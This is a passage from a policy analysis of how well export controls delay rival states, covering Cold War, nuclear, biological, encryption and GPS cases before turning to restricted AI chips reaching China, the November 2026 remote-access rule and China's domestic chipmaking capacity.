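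In *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, a review for the Hoover History Lab, Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) mainly blame the Soviet system for the country's technological lag. The gap did not close between 1969, when Washington relaxed its controls, and 1979, when it tightened them again. Soviet planners had organised research around copying foreign products, and secrecy kept laboratories and factories from learning from each other. Smuggled computers also did not come with the engineers, analysts and managers that a computing centre needed. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives an example from the chemical industry, where Soviet plant managers made British exporters change the instruction "open valve A" to "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise".

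The 1970s are not a clean test, however, because CoCom kept many of its controls throughout the decade. According to a US intelligence estimate released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, Western technology was a major factor in Soviet advances in microelectronics and computers since the early 1970s. If imports and thefts helped that much, stricter denial of the technology should have slowed those advances.

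The controls and the Soviet system probably made each other's effects worse, because an economy that struggles to develop its own technology suffers more when it cannot buy someone else's. It is therefore almost impossible to tell how much of the Soviet lag each caused, and experts differ on how much the controls achieved. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". Philip Hanson, who wrote a standard study of Soviet technology imports, said only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. The National Academies panel found evidence that controls slowed Soviet acquisitions and raised their price.

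None of this stopped the Soviet Union from being a dangerous military rival for four decades. The National Academies' *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel* explains that Moscow met its military objectives by giving military research first claim on resources and key people. Much of the shortage fell on the civilian economy, as the sceptics would expect of a state that can choose who gets scarce inputs.

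CoCom's record may make today's controls on China look more promising than they are. CSET's *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* describes the United States and China as far more evenly matched than the Cold War rivals were. *Hard Then, Harder Now* adds that Chinese firms absorb foreign technology and innovate with it, though Levin and colleagues think China shares some of the Soviet Union's organisational problems.

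### Nuclear supplier controls

Nuclear programmes are easier to judge because historians can usually date a state's first bomb, at least roughly. The most important controlled input has been the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the uranium usable in weapons from the rest. A declassified American study in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) concluded more than fifty years ago that a small secret centrifuge plant would generally not be too difficult to build. The United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands have had an understanding since 1960 to keep centrifuge technology secret.

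*Pakistan* got the technology despite export controls. In January 1972 its leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, reportedly asked his scientists for a bomb within three years, according to NPEC's *Could Anything Be Done to Stop Them*. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working in the Netherlands, stole Dutch centrifuge designs, and Pakistan bought parts from Western firms. When Britain restricted sales of the electrical equipment that drives centrifuges, Pakistan bought components and assembled its own. In 1978 France backed out of selling Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium, but China provided a bomb design, help with enrichment and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2010).

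Pakistan could probably build a bomb by the mid to late 1980s, at least ten years later than Bhutto wanted. But he had based his deadline on the Manhattan Project, which was not a realistic model for a poor country. The sources agree fairly well on what Pakistan bought and stole, but not on how much of the delay the controls caused.

*Iraq* began a secret bomb project after Israel destroyed its unfinished reactor in 1981. At the Wilson Center, the former inspector David Albright described how the German company H+H Metalform became a key supplier of Iraq's centrifuge programme. He said the 1991 Gulf War, not inspectors or export controls, had exposed the programme. Yet Iraq produced no highly enriched uranium despite spending about a billion dollars over nearly a decade, according to the political scientist Jacques Hymans in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*. The scandal led the Nuclear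 Suppliers Group to adopt guidelines for dual-use goods in 1992, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls*.

*Iran* started its enrichment programme in the mid-1980s and bought centrifuge designs and parts from Khan, who had turned his smuggling network into an export business. It later faced much tighter controls than Pakistan had, as well as sanctions, sabotage and negotiated limits. Iran first enriched uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, in 2021. No reliable estimate separates the effect of export controls from these other pressures, and Iran's leaders may not have wanted a finished bomb as soon as possible.

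### Could these states have built centrifuges without imports?

R. Scott Kemp, a former State Department science adviser, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that technology controls can no longer stop a determined state. He studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly every state could build a basic 1960s design without foreign help or controlled goods. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing tools improved.

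*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* presents a different picture of the countries that caused the most concern. It holds that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and therefore relied on foreign procurement. That they bought parts does not prove they had no alternative, however, since a state that can build something may still find it quicker to buy. The most that a perfect export control can gain is the difference:

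maximum delay = time to succeed without imports − time to succeed with them

If a state needs eight years with imported parts and twelve without, a perfect control delays it by four years and a leaky one by less. Kemp's evidence suggests that the difference between the two timelines has shrunk for simple centrifuges. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* expects something similar for AI, with export controls delaying states only for a limited time as the cost of acquiring a given capability falls.

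The difference is larger for a state with weak engineering. Kemp accepts that Libya's own institutions, and possibly Iraq's, held back their programmes, and that technical barriers can make such problems worse. Export controls may therefore delay badly run programmes most, although those programmes were the least likely to succeed anyway. The Institute for Science and International Security favours controls more than Kemp does and proposes a treaty to make them universal, but it too warns that they may not slow a programme long enough for other measures to work.

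New suppliers make denial even harder. Braun and Chyba found that developing countries were helping one another's nuclear and missile programmes, directly and through private networks. In 1990 one could still argue that the new suppliers sold mostly less advanced goods and were usually cautious.

### Why badly managed programmes fail

Hymans counts seventeen serious attempts to build nuclear weapons. All seven that began before about 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later attempts had succeeded when he wrote in 2013, and those three took about seventeen years. The necessary knowledge and equipment had become easier to get, so if access to technology decided the outcome, the later attempts should have been faster and more successful.

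Supplier controls developed over the same period as the slowdown, but Hymans argues that they do not explain it, because they were weak until the early 1990s and the slowdown was already evident in the 1970s and 1980s. Wealth does not explain it either, because the countries that failed were, on average, richer per person at the start than those that succeeded.

Hymans blames the failures on political interference. In the successful early projects, scientists and engineers controlled their own work, even in Stalin's Soviet Union. In many later projects, rulers overrode technical decisions and promoted loyal followers over competent staff. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's distrustful and domineering management wore down initially enthusiastic scientists. But Hymans's theory probably does not explain every failure. American pressure helped stop weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan, and a project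 that ends under pressure was not necessarily badly run.

China's first bomb is the most instructive case for the present dispute. Moscow, the project's only major supplier, withdrew its experts in 1960, when China was also under a Western embargo. China was very poor but made the project a priority, and it tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its original target. Hymans credits the project's success to Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, who put expertise ahead of political loyalty and protected the scientists from Mao's campaigns. The Soviet withdrawal did not stop the project, but it may have delayed it, since China had already received a great deal of help and might have finished even earlier with more.

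### Biological programmes

The Soviet biological weapons programme is better evidence about treaties than about export controls. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded the work it banned. In 1973–74 it created Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the standard history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, traces the programme back to the 1920s and describes rapid growth between 1970 and 1990. Estimates of its size range from about 30,000 people for Biopreparat alone to more than 60,000 for the whole programme.

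In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it without inspections. They learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

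No estimate shows that outside controls delayed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and few existed that could have delayed it. The Australia Group did not agree on common controls for biological goods until the early 1990s. The Soviet government's own long campaign against genetics, which lasted until the mid-1960s, had harmed the country's biology more than outside controls did. Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that the programme cost billions of roubles and added nothing to the country's security. Historians are confident that the programme was huge, but they are less sure how well its newer weapons would have worked, because Russia still keeps much of the record secret.

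Iraq revived a smaller biological programme in the mid-1980s and had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents by the 1991 war. It bought much of what it needed openly, including microbes that an American culture collection sold under US government export licences. When Switzerland did not grant an export licence for large fermenters, Iraq took equipment from a veterinary laboratory instead. The refusal inconvenienced Iraq, but nobody has shown that it significantly delayed the programme.

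Trade records were more useful for finding Iraq's biological weapons programme. UN inspectors learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported far more microbial growth medium than its hospitals could plausibly use, including through sales that officials had approved. Faced with this evidence, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological agents. After a senior official defected the next month, it also admitted putting them into weapons. The inspectors established that the programme existed and what its main products were, but gaps in Iraq's records left them unsure of the total quantities.

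### Encryption and satellite navigation

Until 1996, US law treated strong encryption as a munition, partly so that American intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign communications. Companies could generally export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days by trying possible values on borrowed computers.

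Foreign governments did not need American encryption products, since the major powers had their own cryptographers. Other users could download PGP, a free American encryption program that spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. A 1999 George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The United States dropped most of its restrictions on encryption exports in 2000.

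There is no sign that American export rules on encryption delayed a major state. They probably did slow the spread of strong encryption among ordinary users, because American companies often found it easier to sell a weak version abroad. They also made American users less safe. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade encryption. Anyone can copy a published AI model at almost no cost, as with encryption software, whereas each chip has to be manufactured.

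When a supplier might withdraw access to a technology, other states may build their own, as they did with the Global Positioning System (GPS). The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000 and could deny it to an enemy in wartime. The Soviet Union began launching its own navigation satellites in 1982. China started its BeiDou system in 1994, offered regional service from 2012 and completed worldwide coverage in 2020. The European Union's Galileo began service in 2016, and India built a regional system after the United States reportedly refused it precise GPS data during a 1999 conflict with Pakistan.

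Some Chinese accounts say that a lost GPS signal disrupted missile tests during the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis and strengthened Beijing's determination, but outsiders have not confirmed this. China could use GPS during the 26 years BeiDou took to cover the world, so that period does not measure a delay. American policy was not the only reason for the rival systems, since any major military power would want navigation satellites that it controls. Still, China and Europe kept building theirs after Washington improved the civilian signal. Sales of American chips may likewise not end China's drive for self-sufficiency, because a buyer who fears a future cut-off may want a substitute even while supply is good.

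### The conditions that went with success

Four conditions recur in accounts of effective controls: few suppliers, agreement among them, physical goods, and a target that was slow or badly run.

| Case | Delay from controls, and how certain | Few suppliers? | Did they agree? | Physical goods? | Slow or badly run target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet computers and chips | Perhaps 2–5 years; disputed | At first | Mostly, but less from the 1970s | Mostly | Yes |
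| China's bomb after 1960 | None against its schedule; true effect unknown | Yes | Largely | Mostly | No |
| Pakistan's bomb | Probably some; no agreed figure | At first | No, China helped | Partly, designs leaked | Partly |
| Iraq's nuclear project | Probably small before 1991; fairly certain | No | Weakly | Mostly | Yes |
| Iran's nuclear programme | Probably some; hard to separate from other pressures | No, Khan also sold | Mostly after 1992 | Partly, designs leaked | Yes, in Hymans's view |
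| Soviet biological weapons | None shown | No | No common controls until the early 1990s | Yes, but microbes reproduce | Partly |
| Iraq's biological weapons | Little, if any | No | No common controls until the early 1990s | Yes, but microbes reproduce | Partly |
| Encryption | None shown for major states | No | Partly | No | No |
| GPS | No estimate; access mostly continued | Yes | One supplier | A signal from satellites | Varied |

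Only CoCom met all four conditions for a long period, and it is the only case with a published estimate of delay in years. This is consistent with the conditions mattering, but nine cases are far too few to measure how much each one contributes. Iraq's nuclear project failed even though its suppliers were careless, so bad management alone can make a project fail. China ran its project well and built a bomb even though its suppliers were few and mostly hostile.

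The list also leaves out how hard the denied input is to make. Pakistan and China eventually produced the equipment they could not buy, and a state with a few engineers can write encryption software. None of these cases involved both a capable, well-funded target and an input as hard to copy as advanced chipmaking machines, so we cannot infer directly from them how well controls would constrain China's AI programme.

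The record is also biased, because a programme that never began leaves little trace. SIPRI's *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* describes every known diversion of civilian nuclear imports to weapons as a failure of export control, which is nearly true by definition. Nicholas Miller (2014) similarly argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that governments that would suffer most from sanctions tend not to start a weapons programme, so sanctions fall mainly on the governments least likely to give in.

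A simple example shows how large the bias could be. Suppose twenty governments consider building a weapon, and the cost and difficulty they expect because of controls deter twelve. If controls also cause two of the other eight to fail, historians who count only the programmes that were started would see a success rate of 25 per cent. But controls stopped fourteen of the twenty governments, so the true rate is 70 per cent. Undiscovered programmes would bias the record the other way, making controls look more effective than they are.

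The cases where governments were deterred matter a great deal for judging export controls as a whole, but less for predicting how controls will affect China's AI programme. Beijing has already decided to fund that programme, so the closest comparisons are with governments that went ahead with theirs.

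## How much restricted computing power still reaches China

Chinese developers can get restricted computing power by buying chips that the US government has licensed, renting chips in data centres abroad, or acquiring smuggled or diverted chips. Renting is the largest of the channels with recent estimates, and it appeared to be legal until November 2026. Smuggling is the hardest to measure. Analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same amount.

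| Channel | Best available figure | Basis | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed sales | "Minimal" H200 exports by July 2026; about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong by November | An official's description; press reports | How many chips cross to the mainland |
| Rentals abroad | About 1.2 million H100-equivalents in November 2026 | A model that draws on tracked data centres | Who the tenants are |
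| Smuggling and diversion | From 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips in 2024 | A think tank's estimate | How much nobody has detected |

### Licensed sales

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), called H200 exports to China "minimal" in July 2026, which could mean a few hundred chips or tens of thousands. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster. Many of the roughly 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong in November may therefore already count as exports, even though they have not reached a mainland laboratory.

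An H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as an H100, so the Hong Kong stock equals about 600,000 H100-equivalents, or half the estimated rented pool. If Beijing let the chips in, licensed sales would go from almost nothing to a major source of compute. The stock is unlikely to grow much, since Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200.

Licensed chips can also end up with users whom the licence forbids. The Council on Foreign Relations says the exporter must certify that the chips will not serve military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and calls the policy unenforceable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) also questions whether officials can enforce the conditions. A private Chinese buyer could hardly refuse its government's request to use the chips, whatever it had promised Nvidia.

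### Chips rented abroad

ChinaTalk estimated in November 2026 that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of the compute China could use to train its most advanced models. The second share is higher because rented chips sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk put the rented compute usable for frontier training at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. It described all its numbers as illustrative.

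ChinaTalk also says that 1.12 million H200s would about equal China's entire rented pool, so nearly all rented chips must be in clusters large enough for frontier training. If 1.2 million is a fifth of the total, China has roughly 6 million H100-equivalents, about 3.6 million of them usable for frontier training.

The best physical evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large data centres. Using Epoch's data, ChinaTalk counted about 700,000 H100-equivalents added between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, and on the Indonesian island of Batam. Three sites in Johor hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch links to Chinese tenants. Outsiders can estimate a building's capacity fairly well from its size and power supply, but they often have to guess who rents it.

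The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives a somewhat higher figure. It projects that rentals could reach a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. These are forecasts for later dates, whereas ChinaTalk estimated the current share in November. The gap is also smaller than it looks. If China had 4.8 million H100-equivalents apart from rentals, as ChinaTalk's figures imply, a quarter would mean 1.6 million rented ones instead of 1.2 million. Analysts could easily differ by that much if they disagreed about who uses a few large data centers.

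ChinaTalk's April estimate was higher still, at more than a third of all China's compute. ChinaTalk attributes the new figure to a new model. A real fall is unlikely, because the tracked sites kept growing during those months. The new model probably counts more chips inside China or fewer abroad, since the share depends on both. For example, 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents would be about a third of a 3.5 million total, but a fifth of a 6 million total. An estimate that can change this much in seven months is weak evidence on its own.

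Renting computing power abroad also matters for state-directed development. The Carnegie Endowment found that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. It also reported that large cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers had reserved much of the resulting capacity under five- to seven-year contracts. But a secret military project has good reason to avoid rented chips, because a foreign operator could cut off its access or reveal that it was a customer.

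### Smuggled and diverted chips

The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about the scale of smuggling. Smuggled chips accumulate, so a yearly figure understates the number in use.

Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators have found. Prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged seventeen defendants in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, according to a joint statement from the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026). In a recent case, a man in California is accused of sending more than $300 million worth of Nvidia chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into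 Singapore company*.

At about $70,000 for each installed chip of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, $1 billion buys about 14,000 chips. If they are B200s, each with about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, that is about 32,000 H100-equivalents. Charges covering $5 billion, for example, would represent about 160,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly an eighth of the rented pool. This conversion is rough because many of the chips may have been older models at other prices, and the charges are still allegations.

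The largest open investigation is into Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected its premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Department of Justice then took over the lead in a criminal investigation.

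The Commerce and Justice Departments have not said how many chips Megaspeed bought, or that any reached China, so their investigation adds no confirmed chips to the estimate of smuggling. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) says no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Launches Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Exports*.

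### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed model weights published by Chinese developers. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* concludes from his analysis that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group created six recent models on Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China. No such licence has been reported.

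The method relies on how training begins. A developer first fills the model with random-looking numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called a seed. The chip divides this job among many parallel workers, called threads. Suppose four workers fill a row of boxes in turn, each from its own fixed list. Worker 1 fills boxes 1, 5 and 9. With three workers, it fills boxes 1, 4 and 7. The same numbers end up in different places, so an analyst can infer the number of workers from the layout.

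Nvidia's older Hopper chips, such as the H100, use 270,336 threads for a large job of this kind. Blackwell chips use 303,104 or 311,296, depending on the version. Training later changes most of the initial numbers but leaves some almost unchanged, such as those for words that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the one that best reproduced these nearly unchanged numbers.

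A physical Blackwell chip exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's weights, while an H100 reproduced none, according to the Russian news report *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). The result was the reverse for the older DeepSeek-V3. DePue also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer for all of them.

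AMD's MI300X, which also needs a licence for China, can produce the same layout in an unusual configuration. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) describes a test on 377 values for which Nvidia and AMD chips give different results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched Nvidia on 363 of them and AMD on none. The test was inconclusive for the other five models, though DePue thinks AMD chips are a very unlikely explanation.

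A more serious limitation is that the traces show only which chips produced a model's first numbers, and a developer could have done the training on other chips. They also don't show whether a company smuggled its chips or rented them in Malaysia, which appeared to be legal at the time. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed the result, but no outside group has repeated all the tests on physical chips. The newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu and others still show Hopper layouts.

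DePue also estimated how many chips each training run needed:

number of chips = 6 × P × D / (0.35 × F × t)

P is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), D is the number of tokens in the training data, F is the chip's peak speed and t is the length of the run. The factor 0.35 is the assumed fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. For DeepSeek-V3 the formula gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed.

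The best estimate for Kimi K3, Moonshot's July 2026 model, is 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips, within a full range of 1,000 to 8,000. The best estimates for five of the six models total 6,600 to 9,250 chips. The Russian report gives about 12,000 for the same five, including 4,500 for Kimi K3, which shows how uncertain these estimates are.

Depending on the version, 6,600 to 9,250 Blackwell chips are equivalent to roughly 15,000 to 32,000 H100s, or 1 to 3 per cent of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates are in the rented pool. Developers need many more chips for experiments and for serving users. But a state that wanted one strong model could probably complete the final training run with a tiny part of the restricted computing power that reaches China. Cutting off most of that supply would limit China's AI industry as a whole much more than it would limit a priority project.

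### What the November 2026 rule changes

BIS released the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The National Law Review (2026) calculates that 334 B200s would exceed it, as would five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks.

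All five training runs in DePue's calculations would exceed this limit if his best estimates are right. The smallest, for MiniMax-M3, used 500 to 600 Blackwell chips, which have a combined TPP of at least 18 million. A developer could do that run on 333 B200s, just under the limit, but it would take 1.5 to 1.8 times as long. The rule adds together data centres that share work or resources, even if only digital links connect them, so an operator cannot avoid the limit simply by spreading the chips over several buildings.

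Sellers must also collect the data centre's screening records on the companies that rent from it, including who owns or controls them. If the centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Without this presumption, a seller could avoid the rule by not asking. The rule also covers a data centre that trains a model on behalf of a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

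A separate part of the rule, aimed at diversion, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that licences are also required for the United Arab Emirates, with a separate exemption.

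Data centres that already rent above the limit to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That is a strong threat to an operator that wants to keep buying Nvidia's newest chips, but a weaker one to an operator that already has all the chips it needs, because those chips will keep working.

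The rule has two gaps. Its text does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent computing power there, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that users see. An operator must file with BIS to use this exemption, and Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that it excludes systems with generative models.

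The recommender exemption could matter a great deal in Johor. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites there, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a short-video company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. The same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day, and BIS would have to tell the difference. A broad reading of the exemption could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through", warned Chris McGuire, who has testified to Congress on chip controls.

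The rule may also be vulnerable in court, and a data centre with a seven-year Chinese contract would have a good reason to sue. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the agency had also backed a bill to control remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule already banned many of these rentals, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

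### How much delay depends on enforcement

ChinaTalk's estimate of slightly more than a month of delay for every 10 percentage points of rented compute stopped leaves open how much the rule will stop. That depends on how many rentals the rule covers, how many of those get licences and how many of the rest continue illegally:

share stopped = share covered × (1 − share licensed) × (1 − share leaked)

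ChinaTalk estimates that the rule covers nearly all publicly visible rented frontier compute. The other shares are unknown, so the scenarios below are only illustrative. They assume that each further 10 percentage points adds the same delay.

| Enforcement | Covered | Licensed | Leaked | Share stopped | Delay by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 5% | 10% | 81% | Just over 8 months |
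| Moderate | 95% | 25% | 30% | 50% | Just over 5 months |
| Lax, with a broad recommender exemption | 70% | 50% | 50% | 18% | About 2 months |

The same rule text can therefore produce a delay of two months or eight. Uncertainty about how far the rule reaches in practice accounts for about half of the spread in ChinaTalk's results.

Some customers and suppliers reacted before any enforcement. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern. Large American companies have too much at stake to ignore such a warning, but a small intermediary set up to serve one Chinese client has much less to lose.

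### Whether Washington can enforce it

BIS is small for this task, with only about 600 employees in 2025 and a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. It expects the November rule to add about a hundred licence applications a year to the hundred it expected from the H200 policy.

ChinaTalk says BIS's licence processing times have risen steeply in the last few years. Slow licensing can work like a temporary ban, as it did when ByteDance and Alibaba applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all the applications without action. Those chips would have roughly doubled China's pool of rented computing power. But delays also hold up lawful buyers and give some of them a reason to look for smugglers.

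Investigations are slow as well. Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, and two years later no charges had been reported. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a prosecution may succeed only after most of a diverted chip's useful life has passed. Prosecutions could still deter other traders, and the Department of Justice says that Commerce's penalties in export cases have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration.

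Disagreement within the government may be a bigger problem than staff numbers. When BIS announced the remote-access rule, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. WilmerHale take this statement as a sign that departments were split over whether to issue the rule at all. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS must now decide licences under a rule that it did not write and that gives no criteria for approving remote access.

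Technology could make up for some of the missing inspectors. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location and exporters to report signs of diversion. Officials in Washington could then detect that a chip sold to Malaysia had ended up in China without inspecting the site. But location checks would do little about rentals, in which a prohibited customer uses a chip that stays where the seller said it would be. To detect those, officials need the data centre's customer records.

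### The data that would settle the question

Commerce can already demand records that would answer much of the question about licensed sales. Exporters need to know how many of each product they have shipped to China, because the January 2026 policy caps that number. Publishing the total for China every quarter would replace the description "minimal" with a figure. Chinese customs records would show how many of the Hong Kong chips went on to the mainland, but Beijing is unlikely to release them in that detail.

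To measure rentals, researchers need the tenants' names and how many chips each one uses. Sellers now have to collect data centres' screening records, and BIS could combine these into a regional total without revealing individual contracts. That total would largely settle the difference between ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress. The new monthly reports on the five countries will help less, because they cover only buyers with American parent companies.

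Measuring smuggling requires random inspections, because cases that begin with a tip provide little evidence about the chips nobody has reported. If inspectors picked 300 chips at random from those sold to a country and found them all where they were declared to be, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent were missing. They would need a larger sample in practice, since smugglers usually divert whole shipments rather than single chips. Epoch estimates that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, according to Owen. One per cent of those is 2,750 chips, which could be enough to train another Kimi K3 if they were Blackwells.

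## Whether China can replace the chips it is denied

If Washington stops foreign chips from reaching China, China's computing power will depend on the chips it can make itself. Engineers design an AI chip, a factory prints the circuits on silicon wafers, a packaging plant joins the pieces to stacks of memory, and programmers write the software that developers need to use the chip. The slowest stage limits output, and export controls affect each stage differently.

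### Design

Design is the stage of chipmaking where China is strongest. In late 2018 Apple and Huawei were the only companies selling smartphones with 7-nanometre (nm) processors, according to CSIS. Both companies designed their own processors, and TSMC made them. The nanometre figure refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits.

Washington restricts some American chip-design software. Its rules also stop Chinese designers from having advanced AI chips made abroad (Council on Foreign Relations), which hurts them more. They have to turn to SMIC, a partly state-owned company and the only one in China that mass-produces 7 nm processors. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate problem than design.

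### Lithography and fabrication

SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019, but the Dutch government cancelled the export licence that July under American pressure, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. SMIC instead uses older immersion machines, which shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a layer of water. Their light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV, so it cannot print the finest lines in one exposure.

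Factories get round this with multi-patterning, splitting a dense pattern into two or more sparser ones and printing them one after another. According to AEI, a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, about a dozen of which need multi-patterning. Each extra exposure takes machine time, and because it has to line up almost perfectly with the last, more chips come out faulty. AEI cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, with a yield (the share of chips that work) as low as 20 per cent. Few companies would accept this if they had another supplier, but Huawei has none, and a state that wants the chips can cover the loss.

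China has plenty of the older immersion lithography machines. AEI estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 in 2024, each with a theoretical limit of 2.4 million passes a year. At roughly 100 passes per wafer, those 90 alone could in theory print about 2 million wafers a year. SMIC's advanced capacity is much lower. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that it would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, or 540,000 a year. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) gives less than 20,000 a month for China's top chipmakers together, with a target of 100,000 within one or two years. No machine runs at its theoretical limit, and many of those in China make older chips or were still waiting to be installed.

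China has also begun producing immersion machines, according to a July report, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). But the manufacturers aim to make only five a year, while ASML makes 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). At five a year, they would need 18 years to make as many as Chinese companies bought in 2024.

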